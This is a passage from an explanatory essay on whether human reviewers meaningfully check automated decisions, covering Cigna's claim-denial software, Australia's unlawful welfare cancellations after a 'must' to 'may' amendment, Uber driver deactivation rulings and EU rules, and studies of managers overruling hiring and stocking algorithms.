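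Appeals provide even less information about PxDx. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. By contrast, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80 percent of those appeals, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported on.

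### What the new rules ask of the clinician

California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so Cigna could not avoid it by describing PxDx as simple sorting. The law bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances, which nobody can do for fifty patients in ten seconds. An Arizona law, in force since mid-2026, requires medical directors to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

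State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. In February 2024, federal officials told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay, but must assess the patient's condition before ending coverage and may not rely on the prediction alone. The guidance does not stop an insurer from using the prediction to choose the date of that assessment.

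Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a limited set of services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules, and the provider may resubmit it. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a business that can earn more by denying more requests.

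WISeR and California's SB 1120 both require a clinician only for a denial. PxDx already worked that way formally, since software paid the matching claims and a doctor signed the denials. SB 1120 also specifies what the doctor must consider, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. In their July 2026 letter, the two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many of its reviewers are doctors and how it prevents predictive software from unduly influencing them, but not how long the doctors spend on each case.

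## Australian welfare officers and a choice the software left out

Australia's welfare system has had two serious failures of automation within ten years. In the first, known as Robodebt, the government removed checks that officers used to make. In the second, officers still handled every case and Parliament gave them a new choice about whether to cancel payments, but the software kept cancelling payments as if officers had no choice.

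### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The correct benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The software spread this total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

In an invented example with simplified rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a person loses 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

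| While on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software produces a debt of $5,850.

Before Robodebt, an officer who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find their old payslips themselves or accept the average. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law. Front-line staff also understood the rule well enough to recognise that debts were wrong, and they told their managers, but they had almost no discretion and no power to stop the scheme.

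The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies, quotes this passage at the start of *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That report investigates the second failure, in which the human element was still present.

### Three penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, sets the penalties for unemployed people who do not carry out required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Private companies called employment service providers set the tasks for most job seekers and report failures. Officers at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decide on the financial penalties.

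A provider that sees no valid reason for a missed task records a demerit. After three demerits in six months, the provider checks whether the tasks suit the person, and after five, a Services Australia officer checks again. If the officer finds that the person can manage the tasks, the person loses a week's payment for the next failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. A third cancels the payment, so the person gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

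The Ombudsman called the effect of a cancellation potentially catastrophic. In 2025, the usual payment was about $715 to $837 a fortnight, and by one estimate the poverty line for a single adult was $978.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to do the tasks and had no reasonable excuse, so the officer only had to judge the excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may" in the law. An officer who found no reasonable excuse also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate for that person.

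The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The person may have no good excuse for missing the appointment, but an officer could reasonably think that four weeks without income is too harsh a penalty.

| At the third failure | Officer accepts the excuse | Officer finds no reasonable excuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
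| Law before April 2022 | Payment continues | Officer must cancel |
| Law from April 2022 | Payment continues | Officer decides whether to cancel |
| Software, before and after | Payment continues | Software cancels |

In practice, a cancellation after April 2022 went as follows:

1. The provider reported a failure, and the system suspended the person's payment at once.
2. A Services Australia officer spoke to the person and decided whether the excuse was reasonable.
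3. If it was not, the officer recorded the failure in the system.
4. The software immediately cancelled the payment.

The new decision should have come before the cancellation, but the software went straight from step 3 to step 4. In principle, an officer could still have considered whether cancellation was appropriate before recording the failure, but the Ombudsman found that officers did not do this and concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

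Automation bias cannot explain this, because the software gave the officers no recommendation to accept. Most of them probably did not know they had a choice, since the agencies had not changed their procedures. An officer who did know could have spared someone only by accepting an excuse, even a poor one. Polish job counsellors could at least change a profile after the software produced it, although they rarely did.

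Australian law allows computer programs to make social security decisions, which count as decisions of the department's head, so the automation itself was not necessarily unlawful. The courts have not settled whether a program may also exercise discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before letting one do so. Here, neither a person nor a program had considered whether to cancel.

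### How two departments missed one word

The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had planned no changes. The memorandum partly supports this, because it said that processes would stay the same. But it also described the new power as flexibility not to cancel when a penalty "is otherwise not the appropriate response", which is much broader than the existing practice.

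The department's policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment knew this too. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would require, and later said that they had not designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

Services Australia came closest to preventing the error. In April 2021, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill would not change existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later. The Ombudsman thinks Services Australia should have pursued the matter, but notes that the agencies were preparing a large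 bill in a hurry.

Bovens and Zouridis worried that programmers could misread the law when they turned it into code. Here the code matched the law until Parliament amended it.

### Tests the software could pass

Both agencies checked the system's work, but their checks could hardly have found this error. Before each new version of the software, the department tested whether it followed the "business rules", the department's own instructions for what the system should do. Suppose a tester invented a job seeker with a third failure and no reasonable excuse. Under the business rules, the payment should stop, so the software would pass the test if it stopped the payment. This was still the case after April 2022, because the business rules still reflected the old law.

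To catch the error, the tester would have had to start from the Act and look for the point at which somebody decides whether to cancel. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends starting from the legislation. Services Australia did check whether the law supported its decisions, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they were unlikely to recognise them as errors.

The department's checks did find faults of a different kind. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) lists defects that affected 1,326 people, most of whom the system had kept in the penalty stage for too long. Here the software had departed from the department's rules, so checking it against those rules could reveal the problem. Even so, the first of these faults lasted from 2018 to 2023, and fixing it created another.

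In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on a separate issue noticed that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman accepts that the legal position may have been unclear at first, but says the department knew enough to act once it had the draft. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

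The amending Act also required the head of the department to create a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and transparency in digital employment services. More than three years later, the department had drafted a framework but not adopted it. It had delayed adoption after the Robodebt report so that the framework would be consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted the draft and revised it later.

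### Whether the missing choice mattered

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful decisions to cancel payments, affecting 964 people. Some outlets give the number of people as 9,642 because they read the footnote mark after "964" as a digit. Another 45 people wrongly lost their payments after the July pause, under a separate power that the department did not suspend until September 2024.

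The 964 do not include people who lost only one or two weeks' payment. The amendment gave officers the same choice over those smaller penalties, which the department paused in March 2025 while it reviewed whether they were lawful.

Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an officer had considered their circumstances. The department's compensation scheme gives a rough idea of how many. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 people, about two thirds of the 964. If reviewers applied that test consistently, an officer's decision would have changed the outcome in most cases. But the estimate is uncertain, because reviewers worked from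 old computer records and their written procedure focused mainly on whether the person had suffered a loss.

The Ombudsman found the scheme unfair because it put too much of the work on people who had not caused the error. The department asked 361 people for more information, in some cases more than three years after the cancellation, and its first letter did not give the date of the decision. Only 54 provided it, and 37 of them qualified. As with appeals against insurers' denials, the people who responded may have had the strongest cases, but some of the 307 who did not provide more information were probably eligible too.

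By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80. That is about $1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by then.

### What officers knew about the person

According to the Ombudsman's second report, officers investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the penalty stage between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27 percent of them after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do, such as going to an appointment at the wrong time. Officers were willing to reject providers' reports when the system let them decide, so it is plausible that they would have used the additional choice if they had known about it.

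The officers would have needed better information to use this choice well. Providers' notes on job seekers' histories were often short and generic, and some gave too little context. In the cases that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the result depended most on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves and whether they were willing to discuss private matters with a stranger.

The earlier checks on whether people could manage their tasks had the same weakness. Officers carried out 3,820 of these checks from July to September 2024 and found that 51 percent of the people could not meet their requirements. In about 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. Someone with the same problem who did not mention it could have gone on to the penalty stage.

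Many of the people who lost their payments would probably have found such a conversation difficult. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46 percent of the group, compared with about 16 percent of those using the employment service. These figures do not show which decisions caused the disparity, because providers had already recorded several failures before an officer considered cancellation.

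Job seekers also learned little about why they had lost their payments. An officer explained the decision by telephone, and the template letter that followed said only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. Information about how to challenge the decision was in small print at the end. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four investigations, and in one of them the officer did not offer the job seeker a review.

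In the penalty stage, the system also suspended payments as soon as a provider reported a failure, while people at earlier stages had five working days to respond. An officer could later reject the report, but the job seeker had to argue the case without knowing when the next payment would come.

### A review that needed correcting

The government also commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system against policy and business rules. Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* drew on program documents, staff interviews and comparisons with other countries. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It found the system had become unstable and its logic did not match the intent of the law.

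Deloitte also compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that none of the other four countries relied on automation as heavily as Australia, and that they mostly used it for analysis rather than for enforcing penalties. They left much more to human judgement in individual cases.

The department published a corrected version of the review, which removed more than a dozen errors, according to the news site Region. The department described the corrections as a small number of changes to references and footnotes. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and admitted that its staff had not followed the proper review and oversight processes. The corrections are a reason to be careful with the review's details, but its main conclusion does not depend on Deloitte alone, because the Ombudsman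 found the same mismatch between law and software and the department has acknowledged it.

### The return of the penalties

In December 2025, the government announced $44 million for repairs, much of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that officers will consider each person's circumstances, including domestic violence and the risk of homelessness, before they reduce or cancel a payment for a missed task. It also says it will remove automated decisions "where required by law".

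The department restarted two of its paused powers on 26 October 2026. It can again suspend payments when people refuse suitable work, and cancel suspended payments if people do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, the head of the department, had made the restart conditional on successful tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The department has also introduced a procedure for consulting Services Australia on new legislation, and says it is testing and mapping every process that could affect a payment.

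The revived cancellation power affects far more people than the one behind the 964 cases. In the joint statement *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups say that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have lost payments illegally. The Ombudsman has noted the concerns about this power but has not confirmed that estimate.

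In at least one known fault in these cancellations, the system counted the four weeks from the day it notified people of their failure instead of the day it told them to reconnect, giving them two days too few. A fault like this could make a very large number of cancellations unlawful, perhaps many more than the number of people who lost money because of it, since only some would have reconnected in those two days.

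The five groups say the department has not answered their questions about whether the system is lawful. They also say that people who want to dispute a penalty routinely wait more than three hours on the phone, and that providers and automated systems have kept suspending payments throughout the reviews. They want the government to abolish the penalties. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the two powers returned. DEWR had finished consulting the public on it and was considering the responses.

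The groups and the department also seem to disagree about which decisions need a person. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the revived power allows cancellation "without human oversight". Duggan's statement discusses human decision-making mainly for the powers that are still paused, including the one Parliament changed from "must" to "may". If the law requires no discretion for the revived power, the department could automate it and still keep its promise, although many more people could lose their payments this way.

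The department expects to restart the remaining powers in early 2027. Officers will then have to make the decision that the software left out. The quality of those decisions will depend partly on how much time officers have for each case. Duggan gives no minimum time or maximum caseload. Economic Justice Australia wants decisions made by people "who take adequate time to understand the person's circumstances".

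## Ride-hailing drivers dismissed after a software alert

Drivers for Uber or its rival Ola rarely deal with a manager. An app offers each trip, states the price and collects passengers' ratings, while other software looks for signs of fraud. The company dismisses a driver by closing, or "deactivating", the driver's account. Some employees handle fraud alerts before an account is closed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether they had played any real part in the dismissals. Uber described its review procedure to the court but offered hardly any evidence of what the reviewers did, whereas Cigna's internal records showed how little time its doctors spent on each denial.

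### How the app allots work and raises alerts

Uber allocates trips through a system called batched matching. According to ComplyCloud, a compliance company, the software groups the nearest drivers and passengers and works out the best match within the group. As a hypothetical example, the best match could be the one that keeps the total waiting time as short as possible.

| | To passenger 1 | To passenger 2 |
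| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

If driver A goes to the nearest passenger, driver B drives 9 minutes to the other one, and the passengers wait 11 minutes in total. Swapping the drivers cuts the total to 6 minutes. Driver A sees only that a closer passenger went to somebody else, and cannot tell whether the assignment was meant to save time or to punish A for refusing trips.

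Passengers also influence dismissals, usually without knowing the rule. Suppose a platform closes accounts whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver who gets five stars from 55 passengers and four stars from 45 averages 4.55 and loses the account, even though every passenger may have thought the ride was good.

Suspected fraud went through more steps. As Uber described the procedure in court, it worked roughly like this:

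1. Software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules, flagged a driver.
2. Uber could block the account temporarily.
3. Two members of its operational risk team, based in Kraków, examined the alert and other facts to confirm or rule out fraud.
4. If both found fraud, Uber closed the account for good.

### Rules that drivers had to guess

Long before the court case, Lee and colleagues (2015) studied what drivers knew of these systems. For *Working with Machines*, they interviewed drivers for Uber and its American competitor Lyft and read their online forums. The companies did not explain how the software assigned trips, so drivers compared experiences and worked out parts of the rule. To stay logged in without getting requests, some parked among other drivers so that the software would pick someone else. Drivers who understood less either took unprofitable trips or refused them and lowered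 their acceptance rate.

Drivers who asked the company for an explanation learned little. Rosenblat and Stark (2016) found in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* that Uber's support staff often answered drivers' emails with templates. A template can be enough for a routine question, such as how to update an insurance document, but a driver who disputes an alert needs someone who can review the case and change the result.

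Drivers still have to guess what the software penalizes, which can put them in danger. Human Rights Watch has interviewed platform drivers in a dozen countries. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because a refusal might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These drivers face the same danger even if the software does not count refusals.

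### Two reviewers in Kraków

The main case concerned four Uber drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, only one of them received any details of the alleged fraud. The drivers relied on the rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which a later section explains.

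Uber answered that people had made the decisions. Its protocols required two reviewers to look beyond the software's information and to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court accepted this in March 2021. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *March 2021*, deactivation followed a unanimous decision by two employees.

The value of a unanimity rule depends on whether the second reviewer thinks independently. Suppose the software flags 100 honest drivers, and a reviewer working alone would wrongly confirm 20 of the alerts. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, on average only 4 drivers will lose their accounts. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, 20 will. If both reviewers approve whatever the software flags, all 100 will. The written procedure is the same in each case, so only records of actual reviews could show which of these Uber had.

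The appeal court found very little such evidence. Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. European guidance also requires a reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision. Uber has publicly described its reviewers as specially trained, but training alone would not have shown what they did in these cases. The court concluded that their part was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

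The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court therefore found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

This is a fairly low bar, because an interviewer can listen and then do what the software suggested. The court does not seem to have asked how often an interview changed the outcome. In the ruling against Uber, the court found only that Uber had failed to show a real review, which is weaker than finding that the reviewers never read the files. The case was about how Uber decided, so it did not settle whether the drivers had cheated.

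Survey evidence suggests that platforms' alerts are often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of them, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed. These figures are self-reported, and some workers who were wrongly deactivated may never have appealed.

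Checking that an alert is accurate is also not enough. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the food delivery company Deliveroo because its system gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. The system could correctly record that a rider had missed a shift and still treat the rider unlawfully, because it ignored the reason.

### A right to reasons that depends on the reviewer

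The court ruled on two other cases the same day. In one, six British drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their ratings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre and a Dutch legal commentary. The other concerned Ola, which gave its drivers a "fraud probability score". Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists the processes the court classified as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud and closing accounts over suspected fraud.

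According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023), Uber and Ola had to name the factors behind a decision and say how much weight each one carried, at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, and Uber feared that fraudsters would use the information. The court replied that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so they had no grounds for withholding everything.

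Of the three parts of understanding a rule, the drivers were entitled to learn which inputs mattered and something about why their own case came out as it did. They did not get the full formula, so a driver might learn that detours weighed heavily but not how many would trigger an alert.

However, the court limited this right to decisions made solely by software, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed could not demand the explanation that the other three could. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The Amsterdam court's reading also creates an awkward incentive, because a company that improves its decisions by adding a real reviewer can then tell drivers less about the software the reviewer relied on.

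Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023, a lower Amsterdam court found that it had still not given two of the drivers a meaningful explanation and owed them €584,000 for 146 days of delay, at €4,000 a day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more information only about its human review, which the appeal court had already called symbolic. Uber again argued that the dismissals had not been automated, but the judge rejected this and suggested that Uber might be withholding information to protect its "business and revenue model".

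### Suspended first, reviewed later

A second dispute concerned the deactivation of drivers' accounts before any human review. In 2020, the French human rights league complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled the complaint because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. In its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL says that the deactivations involved a "complete absence of human intervention".

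Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that between 2018 and 2022 Uber suspended some drivers when its systems flagged them as having made detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. This is compatible with the regulator's finding, which for suspected fraud covers only the temporary suspensions. A person may well have reviewed the case later, but by then the driver had already lost income. Australia's welfare system similarly suspended payments before an officer had heard the job seeker's side.

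The regulator says that software permanently closed some drivers' accounts over low ratings, while Uber says that it has never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* by the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities.

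A new lawsuit extends the argument from dismissal to pay. In its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (an extract from the summons), the foundation WIE International claims that Uber unlawfully lets software set drivers' pay and allocate trips without human involvement. It is suing on behalf of people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. The consultancy Oxera, which the foundation hired, estimates that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour because of the automated decisions, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For the United Kingdom, it estimates that 66.7 percent of drivers lost an average of £5,337. These preliminary figures were produced for one side of a lawsuit, and they imply that about half of the Dutch drivers did not earn less per hour because of the automated decisions.

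Having a person review every trip would be impractical, since passengers expect a car within minutes. If the court finds these decisions unlawful, Uber may have to simplify its rules for pay and allocation, because it could hardly hire enough people to check each offer.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is best known for making it easier for the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers to claim employee status. Its rules on human oversight also cover the self-employed. This matters for Uber's Dutch drivers because, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat them all as employees.

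Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The two employees in Kraków might have formally met this requirement, so the directive's other conditions matter more. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so.

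The protection for overseers addresses the kind of pressure that discouraged Polish job counsellors from changing profiles. A platform that punished a reviewer for rejecting too many alerts would break the rule. But a platform could probably still give its reviewers more alerts than they had time to check carefully, because the rule requires "enough staff" without specifying a number.

Workers also get a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. The driver whom Uber interviewed did not qualify for one under the Amsterdam judgment, but would now. When a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a human review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. That is a long time for a suspended driver who depends on the app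 for rent, although the driver will at least know what to dispute.

National laws implementing the directive were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. Germany's upper house had called on the government to produce one before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

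The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court and ask for fines, but a driver generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. The directive would not yet help the four drivers in the Amsterdam case, because three worked in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, and the fourth worked in Portugal, which missed the deadline.

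## Managers who apply scheduling, hiring and monitoring software

Unlike Uber drivers, shop assistants and warehouse workers usually deal with a manager, who often passes on other people's decisions. Head office typically chooses the software, sets its targets and decides how many hours of labour a shop may use. The same software may also measure the manager's performance. For example, a shop manager who adds a cashier to a busy shift may serve customers better but raise the labour costs on which head office judges the shop.

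Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on how employers use algorithms to control workers. They start from an older division of control into direction (specifying the work), evaluation (checking how well people do it) and discipline (punishing and rewarding them), and find that algorithms serve each purpose in two ways. The table's examples, from an imaginary supermarket, show how all six ways could apply to a manager as well as a cashier.

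| Purpose | Method | For the cashier | For the manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Restricting | The app hides shifts at other branches | The software caps weekly labour hours |
| Direction | Recommending | The app suggests extra shifts | The software drafts the schedule |
| Evaluation | Recording | The till logs scanning speed | The software logs each change to the draft |
| Evaluation | Rating | A list ranks cashiers by speed | A list ranks branches by labour cost |
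| Discipline | Replacing | The slowest cashier loses shifts to others | A manager with poor figures loses the branch |
| Discipline | Rewarding | The fastest cashier chooses shifts first | Low labour costs earn a bonus |

Before algorithms, employers controlled work through means such as assembly lines that set the pace and rule books that prescribed procedures. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can collect more kinds of data, respond faster and be harder to understand than these earlier controls. A manager who departs from the software's plan may therefore hear about it the same day, without knowing how the software produced the plan.

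### What managers report

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) provides the broadest figures on these tools. It surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software, such as allocating shifts, tracking working speed and penalising poor performance.

| Share of managers whose firms use such tools | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
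| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, such as their hours. Tools that penalise poor performance are much less common, at 14 percent across all six countries.

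Among managers who use the tools, 60 percent said their own decisions had improved. They credited better information, faster decisions and more autonomy. But nearly two thirds reported at least one problem. Twenty-eight percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27 percent had trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 27 percent thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers can report both benefits and problems because software can help them finish a schedule sooner even if they cannot explain why it gave someone the late shift.

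The survey recorded managers' opinions of their own work, not what happened to the workers, so it cannot show whether decisions improved. A manager who reports more autonomy may have more say over the schedule, or may just spend less time drawing it up. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

The other 73 percent did not necessarily understand the software. Some may have been wrong about its inputs without knowing it, like the child protection workers in Douglas County. What managers say about overriding software may also differ from what they do, as may have been the case with Polish job counsellors.

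### Recruiters who overruled a job test

Hiring offers a better test of managers' judgement, because a firm can see how long each new employee stays. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was costly because the firms paid for new workers' first weeks of training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

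The firms introduced an online test with questions on computer skills, personality, reasoning and hypothetical work situations. The vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and its algorithm used the results to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour and were encouraged by their firms to consider it, but they could still hire whomever they preferred. The formula was proprietary, so recruiters probably knew what the colours meant but not how the answers produced them.

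After a firm introduced the test at a location, new employees there stayed an estimated 25 percent or so longer than they would have without it. The researchers then asked whether recruiters improved on the test by overruling it.

A recruiter makes an exception by hiring someone with a worse colour while someone with a better colour goes without a job. The researchers counted every such pair of applicants and divided the total by the largest number of pairs the recruiter could have produced:

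exception rate = (hired yellows × unhired greens + hired reds × unhired greens and yellows) / largest possible number

Suppose that four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs. A recruiter who went against the test as much as possible would hire both reds and one yellow. Each red would be hired ahead of four greens and three yellows, and the yellow ahead of four greens, which makes 2 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 18 pairs. A recruiter who hires two greens and one yellow produces two pairs, because the yellow is hired ahead of the two remaining greens. The exception rate is then 2/18, or 11 percent. Hiring one applicant of each colour produces nine pairs, a rate of 50 percent.

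Dividing by the maximum makes recruiters easier to compare. Without it, a recruiter with hundreds of applicants would seem to overrule the test far more often than one with ten.

The average exception rate was 22 percent. Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for the number and colours of their applicants. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, the people they hired stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

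Recruiters might have had good reasons for some exceptions, such as an impressive interview. If so, the people they chose should have done better than the people they passed over. The researchers could check this for a few applicants who were passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens hired later stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence was clearer when recruiters hired reds first, and the yellows and greens they had passed over stayed roughly 12 and 14 percent longer than the reds.

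Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so there was no sign that they had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. The researchers measured productivity by tasks completed per hour, which they knew for about a quarter of the hires.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turns the job down, a recruiter who then hires a yellow applicant appears to have overruled the test. This error would matter most where green applicants were scarce, but the result held when the researchers included only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

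Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, but the data cannot show which. The study also does not show that a firm should ban exceptions altogether, because it mainly compares recruiters who made many exceptions with recruiters who made fewer. Some exceptions may have been good ones, and a ban could demoralise recruiters.

These recruiters also had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they might never have found out why someone left. A manager who works with new employees every day would have more chance to learn which interview impressions are reliable. The jobs also involved no teamwork, so the recruiters had little need to know who would work well together.

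### When local knowledge helps

Managers' changes to software's decisions are more likely to help when the managers have information that the software lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested this at an American car parts retailer. Software identified poorly selling parts to remove from shops, and the company's buyers could veto a removal. They vetoed more than half, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For a year, the company followed the vetoes in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

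Shops that followed the vetoes were 5.77 percent less profitable overall. The vetoes raised profits on new products by more than 23 percent, but most of the parts had been on the market for longer.

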